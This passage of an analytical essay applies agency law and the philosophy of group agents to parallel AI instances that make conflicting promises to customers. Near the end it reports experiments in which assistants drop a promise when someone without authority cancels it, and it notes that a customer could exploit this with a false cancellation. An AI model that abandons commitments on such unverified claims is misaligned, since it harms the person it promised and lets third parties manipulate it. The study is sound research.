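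The table compares a second buyer's claim for damages under the two approaches. It assumes that the owner and the agent have not agreed on when the agent's authority ends.

| Situation when the second agent signs | *Ahern* | Restatement (Third) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no reason to know about the first sale | No claim | Probably a claim, through actual authority |
| The agent knows, but the owner had told the buyer that this agent could sell | No claim, unless the owner's conduct estops him | A claim, through apparent authority |
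| The agent knows, and the buyer relied only on what the agent said after the first sale | No claim | No claim |
| The agent and the buyer both know | No claim | No claim |

An agent can also lose actual authority by unreasonably missing a message from the principal. In another of Kleinberger's examples, Bligh sends Ahab to buy whale blubber and ship it on the *Peerless*. Bligh then texts him to use another ship, but Ahab has let his phone battery run down and loads the *Peerless*. He no longer has authority to do so, because he would have seen the message if he had acted reasonably.

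By the same reasoning, an instance that can check the shop's stock record but makes a promise without checking it may lack actual authority. The shop cannot use this as a defense against a customer who cannot see the record, because the assistant on the shop's website still appears to have authority.

### The principal and the agent as rival sellers

Article 1916 of the Philippine Civil Code applies when one person contracts with an agent and another contracts with the principal about the same thing, and the two contracts are incompatible. The contract with the earlier date prevails, except that sales are still governed by Article 1544, the double-sale rule, under which priority depends first on possession or registration (Alburo Law Offices, *What Is the Liability of the Principal*, 2022).

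Under Article 1917, the principal owes damages to the person whose contract is rejected, unless the agent acted in bad faith, in which case the agent alone is responsible. In *Hill v. Jebb*, Jebb made one contract himself and Hill made the other. Under this rule, if Hill's buyers had lost the land, Jebb would have owed them damages as long as Hill had honestly believed it was still for sale. In the Minnesota case, the second buyer's agent was equally honest, but the buyer recovered nothing.

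Neither article mentions two agents of one principal, which is the situation in *Ahern* and in a shop with many instances. A lawyer could try to extend the articles to this situation with a 1978 decision, cited by Alburo Law Offices, in which the Philippine Supreme Court held that an agent's act is the principal's act if it falls within the agent's authority. The lawyer could then treat Wheeler's sale as the owner's own and apply the articles to Fairchild's. This is reasonable, but it goes beyond the text.

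Applied to AI instances, the rule on bad faith would, strangely, leave a customer worse off than if the instance had made an honest mistake. Suppose an instance reads in the stock record that Ana has bought the unit and sells it to Ben anyway. If the instance counted as an agent in bad faith, Ben's only claim would be against the instance, which owns nothing.

Article 1916 also works only if it is possible to tell which contract has the earlier date. Article 43 of the same code, in the text that WIPO reproduces, covers uncertainty about the order of deaths. If two people who would inherit from each other have died and nobody can prove who died first, the law presumes that they died at the same time, and neither inherits from the other. Article 1916 has no such presumption. If a court borrowed it for two concurrent contracts, neither would count as earlier, and the court would need another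 way to choose between them.

### What the principal knows through its agents

A principal can have legal knowledge of a fact that no agent ever reported. Under *Pine Mountain Iron Co. v. Bailey*, an 1899 federal decision quoted in *Liability Of Principal To Third Parties Part 3*, notice to an agent counts as notice to the principal because the agent has a duty to report the facts of any transaction they handle for the principal. The rule does not apply when the agent acts for their own benefit and against the principal, presumably because nobody would expect such an agent to report it.

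The agent's job determines what counts as their business. Kleinberger describes an insurance company whose local broker had no instructions about cancellation notices. The broker had implied authority to receive them, so a customer's notice to the broker counted as notice to the company. Kleinberger also imagines a railroad that phones a warehouse after hours and tells a janitor that 150 tractors have arrived. The railroad wants to treat the call as notice and charge $500 a day for late collection, but its case is much weaker if taking such messages isn't part of a janitor's job.

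The instances in Case 1 only sell, so by this reasoning the shop knows about each promise, to Ana and to Ben, as soon as an instance makes it. The shop therefore knows about both promises even if no employee or single instance knows about both. It can't defend itself by claiming it was unaware of one of them.

Bad faith can increase what a seller owes, but it is different from knowledge of this kind. If a shop's logs contain two conflicting promises that nobody has compared, the shop has been careless at most. The case for bad faith is much stronger if an employee notices the conflict and the shop keeps taking both customers' money.

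The rule passes an agent's knowledge to the principal, but not necessarily to the principal's other agents. In *Ahern*, Wheeler knew about his own sale, yet the court described Fairchild as having no notice of it. This distinction helps Ben because, under section 3.09, his instance's authority depends on what that instance should have concluded, and it had no reason to conclude that the unit was gone. The instance can therefore still have authority to sell the unit even if the shop knows it is gone.

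Kleinberger adds that statutes such as the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, have their own rules on when an organisation has notice of a fact. A court hearing Ben's case might have to apply those rules instead.

### Who can prevent the conflict most cheaply

Rasmusen thinks courts usually reach sensible results in agency cases but explain them badly, with overlapping doctrines. He proposes one principle to explain them all, that the loss from a mistaken contract should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. He mostly leaves the agent out of the comparison because agents are often too poor to pay or too hard to sue, and an AI instance is an extreme example because it has no money.

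In his model, the principal spends $c_p$ on preventing mistaken contracts and the other party spends $c_t$. The chance of a mistake is $f(c_p, c_t)$, which falls as either of them takes more care, though each further dollar achieves less. If a mistake causes a loss of $X$, the total cost to keep down is

$$f(c_p, c_t)\,X + c_p + c_t$$

No simple rule gives both sides the right incentive to be careful. Customers have no reason to take care if principals must honour every mistaken contract, and principals have none if mistakes always cancel the contract. If the two sides split the loss, each takes too little care because it bears only part of the loss. Assigning the loss to the side that could have avoided it more cheaply is therefore an approximation, but one that judges and juries can use.

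A shop with many instances can usually prevent clashes more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose its instances make 10,000 promises a month and, without a shared stock record, 1% of them clash with another promise. If each clash costs $80, the shop's instances cause $8,000 in losses a month. A shared record that costs $1,000 a month and reduces the clashes to five would bring the total cost down to $1,400. If every customer instead spent $2 worth of time confirming their order, that would cost $20,000, even if it prevented every clash. Customers may also be unable to confirm much, because the shop's help line may connect them to another instance that has no more information than the first.

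The calculation can favour the shop when customers can easily check what an agent is authorised to do. In one of Rasmusen's illustrations, a principal tells a farmer that an agent may buy sheep once the price of wool abroad reaches a certain level. The agent lies about the price, and the farmer sells without checking. The principal does not have to honour the purchase, because the farmer could have looked up the price. Similarly, a shop could tell customers that its assistant may sell only what a public stock page lists as available. A customer who ignored the page would then have a weaker claim, provided the page was accurate and easy to find.

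Customers should also notice obvious mistakes. Rasmusen considers an agent who offers $700 for a $400 refrigerator in return for slightly faster delivery. If the seller knows that the principal wouldn't value the speed that highly, the principal need not pay. At $450, the mistake is much harder to see, and the principal should pay. If an instance promised Ben the $900 unit for $9, he ought to suspect a mistake. He has no such reason for suspicion at $950, and nothing in his conversation reveals the promise to Ana.

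In ordinary contract disputes, the parties can negotiate around a bad legal rule. Rasmusen points out that this is difficult when the agent who makes the mistakes also does the negotiating. A shop can put "subject to availability" on its website, but an AI instance selling for it might tell a customer to ignore the condition because his item is definitely reserved. The shop would need some control over what its instances say about the condition, as well as what they sell.

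By this test, the owner in *Ahern* probably should have paid. He had authorized two agents on the same day and could have told each to check with the other before signing. The decision is easier to defend for land than for a shop sale, since people rarely buy land and have good reason to contact the owner before such a large purchase. Nobody would expect Ben to do as much research before buying a $950 product from a chatbot.

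The comparison is harder when an outside vendor supplies the instances, because the vendor may be able to connect them to a shared record more cheaply than the shop can. Ben still shouldn't have to work out which firm was at fault. He can claim from the shop, which can then divide the loss with the vendor under their contract.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

Comparing the instances to Wheeler and Fairchild is only an analogy. Kleinberger says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even if it acts as an intermediary. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent agrees to act and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. One model statute for software transactions nevertheless uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Kleinberger calls this term oxymoronic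 in agency law.

Article 7 of UNCITRAL's model law and electronic-transactions statutes like Minnesota's also bind the user of a program, but neither requires proof that the program agreed to anything or had authority in the Restatement's sense.

This leaves the shop in a weaker position than the Minnesota landowner, who won because Fairchild was a separate person whose power had ended. If an instance is only equipment, it never had a power of its own for Ana's purchase to end, and the shop has made two contracts, as if its owner had personally signed both. Ben would not need to show that his instance had actual or apparent authority.

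A drawback of treating instances as equipment is that agency law's tests of reasonable belief no longer apply directly. Those tests explain why a customer may rely on a promise of next-day cleaning but not on a plainly absurd price. Courts would have to get the same protection from other parts of contract law, such as the rules on mistake, or apply the agency tests by analogy. The analogy seems useful because customers rely on a shop's chatbot much as they rely on its counter clerk.

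### Ana, Ben and the consultancy's clients

On either view of the instances, the shop in Case 1 probably has separate contracts with Ana and Ben, assuming each exchange would have made a contract if a human clerk had handled it. The shop put both instances on its website to sell things, and neither instance had any reason to think the unit was gone. *Ahern* would be a poor defence even in a court that still followed it. Wheeler had completed his sale with a deed, whereas Ana's instance had only made a promise, so the shop may still have owned the unit. The shop would also have to prove that Ana's promise came first, and the clocks may not be accurate enough to show this.

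Whoever loses the unit can claim the extra cost of a replacement. If Ben had only an estoppel claim, however, he could recover the cost of a van he had hired but not that extra cost. As Rasmusen explains, estoppel covers what someone lost by relying on a false impression, not the benefit of the bargain they expected.

Suppose, however, that one instance tells Ben that the unit is gone, and he opens new chats until another instance promises it to him. Kleinberger describes a 1983 Minnesota case that suggests he should lose. A construction company's president wrote to a supplier that the company did not owe it for certain services. The supplier then telephoned a vice president, who accepted the debt. The court held that the letter should have made the supplier question whether anyone else could overrule the president. No instance ranks above another, so the first answer Ben received has less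 authority than a president's letter, but it still gave him a good reason to ask the shop which answer was right.

None of this determines who gets the unit, which the shop or a court must still decide by some other rule.

In Case 2, the consultancy probably has a contract with each of the three clients for the same reasons. To use the argument from *Ahern*, it would have to show that the first two promises left the third instance without power to offer 40 hours. Each promise of 40 hours was possible by itself, so nothing would have warned the third instance or its client that the hours were overcommitted. Only the consultancy could see the total, so it could most easily have prevented the conflict. It can choose how to divide the 100 hours, but it owes damages to any client who receives fewer than 40.

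A secret limit would not change this. If the consultancy had told each instance to promise no more than 30 hours, an instance that promised 40 would have exceeded its actual authority, but the client would still have a claim as long as 40 hours was an ordinary amount for such a firm to sell. To enforce the limit against clients, the consultancy would have to tell them about it.

### Whether the employer already knows

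In Case 3, if an outside vendor made both promises, they conflict only if the vendor counts as knowing about the resignation. A court that applied the ordinary rule on agents' knowledge by analogy would treat the vendor as knowing, because the vendor's first instance learned of the resignation while doing the vendor's work.

The vendor has a fairly good reply. The ordinary rule assumes the agent has a duty to pass the news on. If the vendor allowed its instance to promise secrecy, the instance had no such duty once it had made the promise. The exception for an agent acting against the principal does not cover this situation, but the reasoning in *Liability Of Principal To Third Parties Part 3* seems to support the vendor. A court that accepted the reply could find that the vendor had learned nothing it was bound to report, which would remove the conflict.

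If the employer operates the instances itself, the same rule may mean that it knew about the resignation as soon as the employee typed it. Whether the promise of secrecy binds the employer then depends mostly on what it told its staff. If it introduced the assistant as a confidential service, the employee could reasonably believe that the assistant could promise confidentiality, and the employer should not use what it learned. If it gave no such assurance, the employee has good reason to doubt that the employer's own software can promise to keep secrets from the employer, and should ask before relying on the promise.

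The vendor's position is harder if it has agreed to act for both people, perhaps as the employee's careers adviser and the employer's staffing adviser. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must not pass on a principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. But an agent acting for two principals in a transaction between them must tell each of them any facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. If negotiations over the employee's departure count as such a transaction, the vendor could have a duty to disclose the same information it must keep confidential.

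The same rules can prevent the problem, because they also require the agent to tell each principal that it acts for the other. An employee who is told at the start that the vendor also advises the employer can decide not to mention the resignation. The employer could also agree in advance not to be told what employees say in confidence, which would remove the vendor's duty to report it.

### Promises without a principal

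Case 4 falls outside these rules. No operator authorised the promises or appeared to authorise them, so there is no principal. Legally, the developer and the researcher are in much the same position as the customer who bought burial insurance from a swindler.

An operator could become responsible later. If it learned about both promises and confirmed them, it would have ratified them and would be bound by both, even though it could not keep both. Under section 2.05, it could also be liable if it knew that the developer was relying on the promise, for example by cancelling other tests, and did not take reasonable steps to correct the mistake. But the operator in Case 4 has done neither.

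Under agency law, the model cannot replace the operator as principal. Section 3.04 leaves the question of whether something other than an individual can be a principal to the law that governs it. Company law gives companies that capacity, but no comparable body of law gives it to a set of weights. If either promise binds the model, it must be because the instances form a group that can commit itself through its members' statements.

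## The discursive dilemma and what a group has committed itself to

Political parties, courts and committees take positions that outsiders hold them to, although only their members can speak or vote. If the instances of a model form a group of this kind, the group might be the promisor in Case 4, where no operator backs either promise. We would then need to know what a group must do to count as committed to something. Much of the philosophical work on this question starts from a puzzle about judges.

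### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give the judges these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
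| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the judges has made a mistake in logic, but the defendant loses if the court votes on the two issues and applies the law to the results, and wins if the court votes directly on liability. Kornhauser and Sager call this the *doctrinal paradox*. In an earlier article, *The One and the Many* (1993), they suggest that the judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing, for example, how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent.

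Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that tries to base its decisions on shared reasons. In one example, three people who own the company they work for must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each person rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. All three therefore vote against the plan, even though each point in its favour has a majority of two to one.

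### Three instances and one unit

A shop could ask parallel instances to vote, though they don't normally do so. Suppose the shop in Case 1 discovers that it has promised its last unit to both Ana and Ben, and asks three new instances what to do.

| | Deliver to Ana? | Deliver to Ben? | We cannot do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second instance | No | Yes | Yes |
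| Third instance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each instance is consistent. The third, for example, may believe that another customer is about to return a unit. But if the shop follows the majority on each question, it will plan to deliver to Ana, plan to deliver to Ben, and accept that it cannot do both.

A different voting rule would not necessarily help. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, prove that the problem affects a large family of rules. They want the group's judgments to be as orderly as those of a rational individual, which they take to mean three things. The judgments must be *complete*, so that the group accepts either each statement or its negation. They must be *consistent*, so that it never accepts both. And they must be *deductively closed*, so that the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. The rule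 that turns individual judgments into group judgments should also meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of views that rational members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which members hold which views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on how the members judge that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

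The theorem is that no rule can meet all three conditions and always give complete, consistent and deductively closed results. It holds for any group of two or more members if the statements they judge include two independent ones, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

The three instances show why. If we read the last column of the table as "we will not deliver to both", each of the three statements has exactly two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter who the supporters are, and systematicity means it doesn't matter what the statement is about, so the group must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, the first two imply that it will deliver to both customers, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of the third statement, that it will deliver to both. This implies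 that it will deliver to Ana, which the group has declined to accept.

This argument extends to larger groups with an odd number of members. If we add two instances, one that would deliver to both customers and one that would deliver to neither, each of the three statements gains one supporter. In a group with an even number of members, half may think the shop will deliver to both customers and half that it won't, so the rule would have to treat two contradictory statements alike.

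### Ways out for a group that has to decide

List and Pettit conclude that groups that stay consistent do so by giving something up. One possibility is to bring the members' views closer together. If all three instances read an accurate stock record and accept that there is only one unit, none of them will support both deliveries. Ana's supporters and Ben's supporters will then be different instances, so they cannot both be majorities, and the paradox does not arise. The same record would also have prevented the double promise.

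In Case 2, instances that agree on the facts can still produce an inconsistent majority decision. Suppose the consultancy asks three instances which clients should get their full 40 hours, and all three know that 100 hours cannot cover everybody. The first would serve clients 1 and 2, the second clients 1 and 3, and the third clients 2 and 3. Each client gets two of the three votes, so the majority would serve every client, although all three instances agree that this is impossible. The vote on the pay rise followed the same pattern.

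List and Pettit describe a condition under which majority voting gives a group consistent views. The members must be able to stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side of all those who answer no. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question, so the group adopts that member's consistent set of views. The consultancy's instances can't form such a line. Each client has one instance voting against them, and all three of those instances would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

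A group can also give up anonymity by letting one member decide, or at least break deadlocks. In the shop, that member might be a human manager. Or the group can give up systematicity by voting on some questions first and deriving the answers to the rest. If the shop's instances vote first on Ana and on whether they can deliver to both customers, it follows that Ben gets nothing. If they start with Ben instead of Ana, Ana gets nothing. If they vote on Ana and Ben first, they must conclude that the shop can deliver to both, even though it has only one unit. The rule keeps the group consistent, but whoever chooses the order of the questions may also be choosing which customer gets the unit.

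Finally, the group can give up completeness by accepting a statement only if more than a fraction

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of its members support it, where $k$ is the number of statements, counting each statement and its negation as one. The shop has three: deliver to Ana, deliver to Ben, and deliver to both. A statement would therefore need the support of more than two-thirds of the instances. Fewer than a third would reject any statement that passed, so at least one instance would accept every statement that passed, and that instance is consistent. In the table above, though, nothing has more than two-thirds support, so the shop would have no view at all. A debating club can live with that more easily than a shop with two customers waiting.

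List and Pettit also consider accepting inconsistent judgments, or refusing to draw out their implications. They reject both, because such judgments could hardly guide anyone's actions. The shop could not give its warehouse a usable instruction based on all three majorities.

### When earlier judgments constrain later ones

Groups rarely decide everything at one meeting, so Pettit extends the dilemma over time. In his example, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to spend more on other things as well. One member wants no tax rise, more for defence and less for everything else. A second wants no tax rise, less for defence and more for everything else. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's position makes sense, but if the party follows the majority each time, it will end up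 promising to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

In September the party has three options. It can follow its earlier judgments and reject the extra spending, whatever the members now want. It can accept the new vote and the resulting inconsistency. Or it can revise one of the earlier judgments, perhaps by dropping its position on taxes.

Pettit thinks a group may occasionally take the second or third option but cannot make a habit of either. The party has a purpose, and actions based on conflicting judgments can't all advance it. Followers and voters would also stop taking the party seriously if its earlier statements never limited its later ones. A group with a purpose is therefore under pressure to keep its judgments consistent, and will usually let its past judgments determine some of its new ones. Pettit calls this *collectivizing reason*.

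He argues that a group which does this is an agent distinct from its members. It forms judgments, revises them in light of evidence and acts on them, sometimes against what every member would have chosen. Pettit also counts it as a person in a limited sense, because it can state its judgments and answer for failing to live up to them, though he concedes that such persons are of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". An electorate, by contrast, never undertakes to be consistent, so if a poll shows that the public wants lower taxes and more spending on everything, nobody can reproach the public for inconsistency as they could reproach a party.

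Pettit insists that nothing about this is mysterious. If two groups matched exactly in what their members think and in the procedures those members are disposed to accept, the groups' judgments would match too. The procedures are essential because a crowd and a committee might contain people with the same opinions, but only the committee has a way of turning those opinions into a position.

This argument gives the shop a reason to favour earlier promises without relying on Hobbes's idea of giving away a right. Suppose one instance promises Ana the unit on Monday, and Ben asks another instance for it on Tuesday. If the instances form a group in Pettit's sense, Monday's promise should settle what the second instance tells Ben, because nobody can rely on a speaker whose word never limits what it says next. But the argument applies only if Tuesday's instance can find out about Monday's promise.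 In Case 1, the two promises are concurrent, so neither could have constrained the other, even if perfect clocks showed that Ana's came first.

### What members need to know

In a 2007 article, Pettit argued that members need feedback on what their group already holds. Any of the party's three members, for example, could review their own votes and find nothing wrong, because the inconsistency exists only in the totals. To notice it, somebody has to know what the party decided in March and June, and to prevent it, they have to know this before September's vote becomes final. A straw poll can help by showing members what their votes would decide while they can still change them.

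An instance without such feedback is like a party member who has never seen the minutes. In Case 2, the third instance needs to know that the other two have already promised 80 of the consultancy's 100 hours. It doesn't need to read their conversations, so the feedback could be just a running total.

Information alone may not be enough, however. In Pettit's example, he believes that a person called PP holds two beliefs that together imply a third. This gives him no reason to adopt the third belief himself until he realises that he is PP. Pettit applies the same point to groups, whose members will not act on the group's earlier judgments unless they think of those judgments as *ours*. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, quotes Pettit's later statement that members must be ready to "reason and act from the perspective of that common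 centre".

Suppose an instance reads in the shop's ledger that another instance has promised the last unit to Ana. It might treat this as a fact about some other seller, like a competitor's sale. Or it might treat it as a promise the shop's instances have made jointly, so that it cannot offer the unit to Ben. Only the second response makes the ledger a record of the group's commitments. An operator can encourage this response by telling every instance that the entries bind them all, but the instances would also have to keep to the entries when a customer pressed them.

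Even if instances of one model always reasoned alike, they would still need feedback to learn what Ana's instance had already promised. Their agreement would give them only a common policy, such as never promising the last unit without checking the stock system. Someone might argue that instances need less feedback than people do because they share the same weights and so tend to reason alike, but how reliably they do this is a matter for experiment.

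### How promises differ from votes

The comparison between instances and voters is weakest for the conflict between Ana and Ben at the centre of Case 1. The discursive dilemma needs a group of at least three, with different majorities for different statements, but this conflict needs only two instances, each making one promise. Nobody counted votes, so a better method of counting them could not have prevented the conflict.

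Groups also commit themselves without voting, and Pettit's theory allows for this. Most organisations leave particular decisions to officers or small committees. The other members can endorse these arrangements without a vote, as long as everyone knows that they could object or leave, and they do neither. If a party lets its treasurer sign contracts, the treasurer's signature commits the party, which will have trouble if its chair signs an incompatible contract the same afternoon. These conflicting contracts are a much closer parallel to the two promises in Case 1.

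It is less clear whether instances can endorse an arrangement in this way. An instance can't object to a promise it has never heard of, and it usually can't leave the group. It might be able to object to a general rule in its opening instructions, such as "any of you may promise stock on behalf of all". If it could refuse that rule but works under it, it gives at least something like the silent consent of a party member. Case 4 has no such rule.

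A larger difference is that a group can change its judgments without anyone else's permission, but a promisor cannot cancel a promise without the promisee's. In Pettit's account, a person who stops acting on a belief they have expressed can justify this by saying that they changed their mind. Ben would not accept that justification from the shop. Revising the June judgment on defence may make the party's judgments consistent again and settle the matter. The shop can also make its plans consistent by revising its plan to deliver to Ben, but it still owes him the unit unless he releases the shop from its promise.

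So the demand for consistency applies to what the shop intends, and not directly to what it owes. A shop that plans to deliver one unit to two people is confused, but a shop can owe the unit to both and still understand the trouble it is in. Pettit's theory can explain why the shop should settle on one delivery and stop telling both customers that the unit is on its way. It doesn't support the idea that settling on one delivery cancels the other debt, and Owens's account of conflicting promises also suggests that the debt remains.

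Kornhauser and Sager raise a further doubt about how much consistency groups need. They imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both choose by the quality of the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but chooses by convenience, so she prefers the bistro, which is around the corner. If the friends vote on their reasons, they will decide that quality matters most and that the ribs are better, so they will go to the rib restaurant. Yet two of the three prefer the bistro, and Kornhauser and Sager think it would be bizarre to overrule them just to make the group's choice consistent with its reasons.

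They distinguish preferences, on which each person has the final say, from judgments, which have to meet some external standard. The number of units the shop has is a matter of judgment, and so is whether an instance has already promised one. On these questions, the instances need to agree with the facts and with each other. But the shop could promise one product to Ana because she is a loyal customer and another to Ben because he offered more, even if no single principle explained both decisions. Neither customer could complain as long as the shop had both products. A group that makes promises needs to be able to keep all of them together, which is much less than Pettit asks of a deliberating assembly.

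### Objections to group minds

Roth accepts that groups may face the discursive dilemma but doubts that it shows they have minds. He imagines three colleagues at an airport who have to decide whether to take the train. They will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each colleague thinks the train fails a different one of these conditions, so none of them thinks they should take it. But two of the three accept that it meets each condition, and the group decides to take it. Pettit sees this gap between the group's decision and its members' views as evidence that the group has a mind of its own.

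Roth asks why any of the colleagues would then get on the train. If each acts against their own best judgment, the group has become rational at the expense of its members. If each intends to go along with whatever the group decides, boarding the train makes sense. But then the members' own intentions explain everything that happens, and there is less reason to believe that the group also has a mind.

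Pettit can reply that the group's judgments were always supposed to depend on its members and their procedures, and that a position can belong to a group even if we can explain how its members produced it. I doubt any philosopher's theory of mind will matter much to Ana here.

She needs later instances to act on the group's promise to her, and they may do that whether or not the group has a mind.

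Roth's other objection is more serious for promises. If someone decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday, and nothing relevant changes, they don't normally ask on Saturday whether to go, because their intention has settled it. Suppose a group forms an intention that one member, Andre, has to carry out. Pettit says that individuals always have the final say on whether to act for their group. But if it is still up to Andre, the group has not settled the matter, and Roth doubts that it really intended anything.

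One possible reply is that somebody else will step in if Andre refuses. Roth answers that there may be nobody else, and that someone would still have to find the replacement on the group's behalf. Another reply is that the group can intend something if it can reliably predict that a member will do it. Roth thinks this leaves out the commitment. If a department decides that someone should speak to its chair about a hiring decision and everyone forgets, the department has failed to carry out its intention, not just made a bad prediction.

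The first reply works better for instances than for people, because an operator can start another instance whenever one fails. This also makes Roth's question about who finds the replacement harder to avoid. In the shop, the operator or its software finds it, which suggests that the operator settles whether Ana gets her unit. In Case 4, no operator has taken on that job. If every later instance decides afresh whether to report a fault, the developer has been told only what one instance hoped the others would do.

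Roth's own solution is that a member can act directly on the group's intention, without first deciding separately whether to go along with it. An instance would fit this description quite well if it read "reserved for Ana" and shipped her the unit without reopening the question, but not if it treated the entry as a suggestion.

A more modest theory explains group commitments without a group mind. On this view, members who publicly accept certain premises together commit themselves to using them when they reason as a group. Each can change their private opinion, but the shared premises continue to constrain what they do together until they jointly abandon them. This explains why the party's March decision still matters in September. The theory probably suits AI instances better than Pettit's does, since it avoids a dispute about minds, but the instances still need feedback to know what they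 have accepted.

The philosopher Carol Rovane agrees with Pettit that groups can be persons, but objects that he gives too much priority to their human members. In her view, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to making a set of thoughts and actions fit together rationally. That set can be the size of one human being, or larger or smaller. When people form a group agent, some of their thoughts and actions belong to the group's point of view, which leaves each of them with less than a whole human life. The boundaries between agents result from effort and are not fixed by nature.

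Pettit replies that people generally choose whether to join, serve or leave a group, and that others praise or blame them individually for what they do on its behalf. He also thinks it makes little sense to imagine a natural person and a group person competing inside one head. Two people with opposed personal commitments who cannot agree can toss a coin, but it is hard to picture that happening within a single mind.

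These replies are persuasive about people but mostly don't apply to instances, which don't choose to join the others, usually can't leave, and are rarely blamed individually. Rovane's view therefore seems more useful here. It implies that neither shared weights nor separate conversations determine by themselves how many agents there are. Ten instances that keep a common record and work to stay consistent could form one agent, while another ten running on the same weights form no agent beyond the individual instances. The number of promisors would then depend partly on how someone has set up the instances.

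### Whether the instances form one promisor

These theories suggest a test for whether several instances have made their promises as a single party. The instances must have an accepted way for one of them to speak for all. When one makes a promise, the others must learn of it and treat it as limiting what they can promise next. A promisee must also be able to complain to something that can respond for the whole group. Occasional failures don't matter much, since parties and people also contradict themselves, but a group that never tries to be consistent is more like the public in an opinion poll.

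In Case 2, whether the instances have contradicted themselves as a group depends on details that the case leaves open. Suppose the consultancy's instances share a running total of promised hours, and each refuses to promise more than remains. If a software fault lets through a third promise of 40 hours, the instances have contradicted themselves as a group. Their shared record shows the total of 120 hours, so they can be expected to notice it, stop making promises and warn the clients. If they share nothing, they are only three separate instances with one promise each, and no group has contradicted itself. The consultancy can be legally bound to all three promises either way, so the clients are no worse off legally.

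The test does not determine which client should lose out. Giving priority to earlier judgments would put the third client last, but the group could also revise its plan and divide the hours equally. Both plans are consistent, and neither reduces the clients' claims against the consultancy, which come from the promises made to them.

The test matters most in Case 4, because there is no operator to fall back on. The instance that promised the developer an immediate report had no accepted way to speak for the others. Its promise never reached the instance talking to the researcher, and nothing in the case suggests that a later instance would learn of either promise. So the two instances did not form one promisor, and their promises are empty in Tang and colleagues' sense and do not conflict.

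This could change if every instance of the model could read and write a shared record of promises, worked under a rule that any of them could commit the rest, and regularly kept to the entries. A promise to report faults at once would then give the next instance a reason to refuse the researcher's request, or at least to tell the researcher about the earlier promise. If both promises still got onto the record, the group would owe the developer a report and the researcher silence. It would know whom to ask, unlike the instances in Case 4, and would have to ask one of them to release it from its promise.

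Under this test, a group can awkwardly avoid being a promisor by staying disorganised. A shop gains nothing from this, since the law can hold it to its instances' promises whether or not they keep records. But in Case 4, the less the instances share, the weaker the developer's claim against anyone becomes. Pettit's argument offers some protection, because people stop relying on a group that never keeps track of its promises. This protects the developer only if it can tell what kind of group it is dealing with, and an instance's confident promise looks the same whether or not any other instance will hear of it.

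## Experiments and incidents involving parallel AI instances

No published study appears to have tested whether instances of one model keep each other's promises. A direct test would have one instance promise the last unit to Ana and another promise it to Ben. It would then give the instances a way to discover the conflict, and record which promise they kept, how soon they told the other customer and what they offered to make up for the broken promise. Existing experiments cover parts of this sequence, but mostly with agents that share a budget, a calendar or a piece of code and have made no promises to anyone.

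Nobody seems to have measured how often parallel instances overcommit a real business either. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, calculate how often it should happen in a mirror image of Case 1, where a buyer who needs one unit sends AI negotiators to several sellers at once and may end up with more than one deal. If there are $m$ negotiators and each has a chance $q$ of reaching a deal, the expected number of surplus deals is

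$$mq - \left[1 - (1-q)^m\right]$$

The first term is the expected number of deals, and the bracket is the chance of getting at least one. With five negotiators who each have a 30% chance of success, the buyer has an 83% chance of getting the unit and a 47% chance of agreeing to buy at least two. A sixth negotiator would raise the chance of success by only 5 percentage points while adding an average of 0.25 surplus deals. The best number of negotiators therefore depends partly on the cost of backing out of a deal. These figures come from a mathematical model that assumes sellers decide independently, not from observing AI models negotiate.

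### Keeping and cancelling one promise

The closest experiment on promises themselves, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), involves a single assistant. In a company chat channel, the assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. Later, somebody tells it not to bother. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from the promise. The researchers ran six models through 1,440 scripted episodes that varied who spoke and how.

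Without a policy, the larger models gave up promises too easily. When a colleague with no authority directly cancelled Alice's request, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%. When Alice's manager cancelled it, they dropped the promise in 100% and 97% of runs. Some smaller models made the opposite mistake. After Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs, often a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation.

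Ben could exploit the first weakness by telling his instance that Ana no longer wants the unit. When a colleague reported second-hand that Alice had cancelled, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with Alice in 44% of runs, but four of the six models did so in 10% or fewer.

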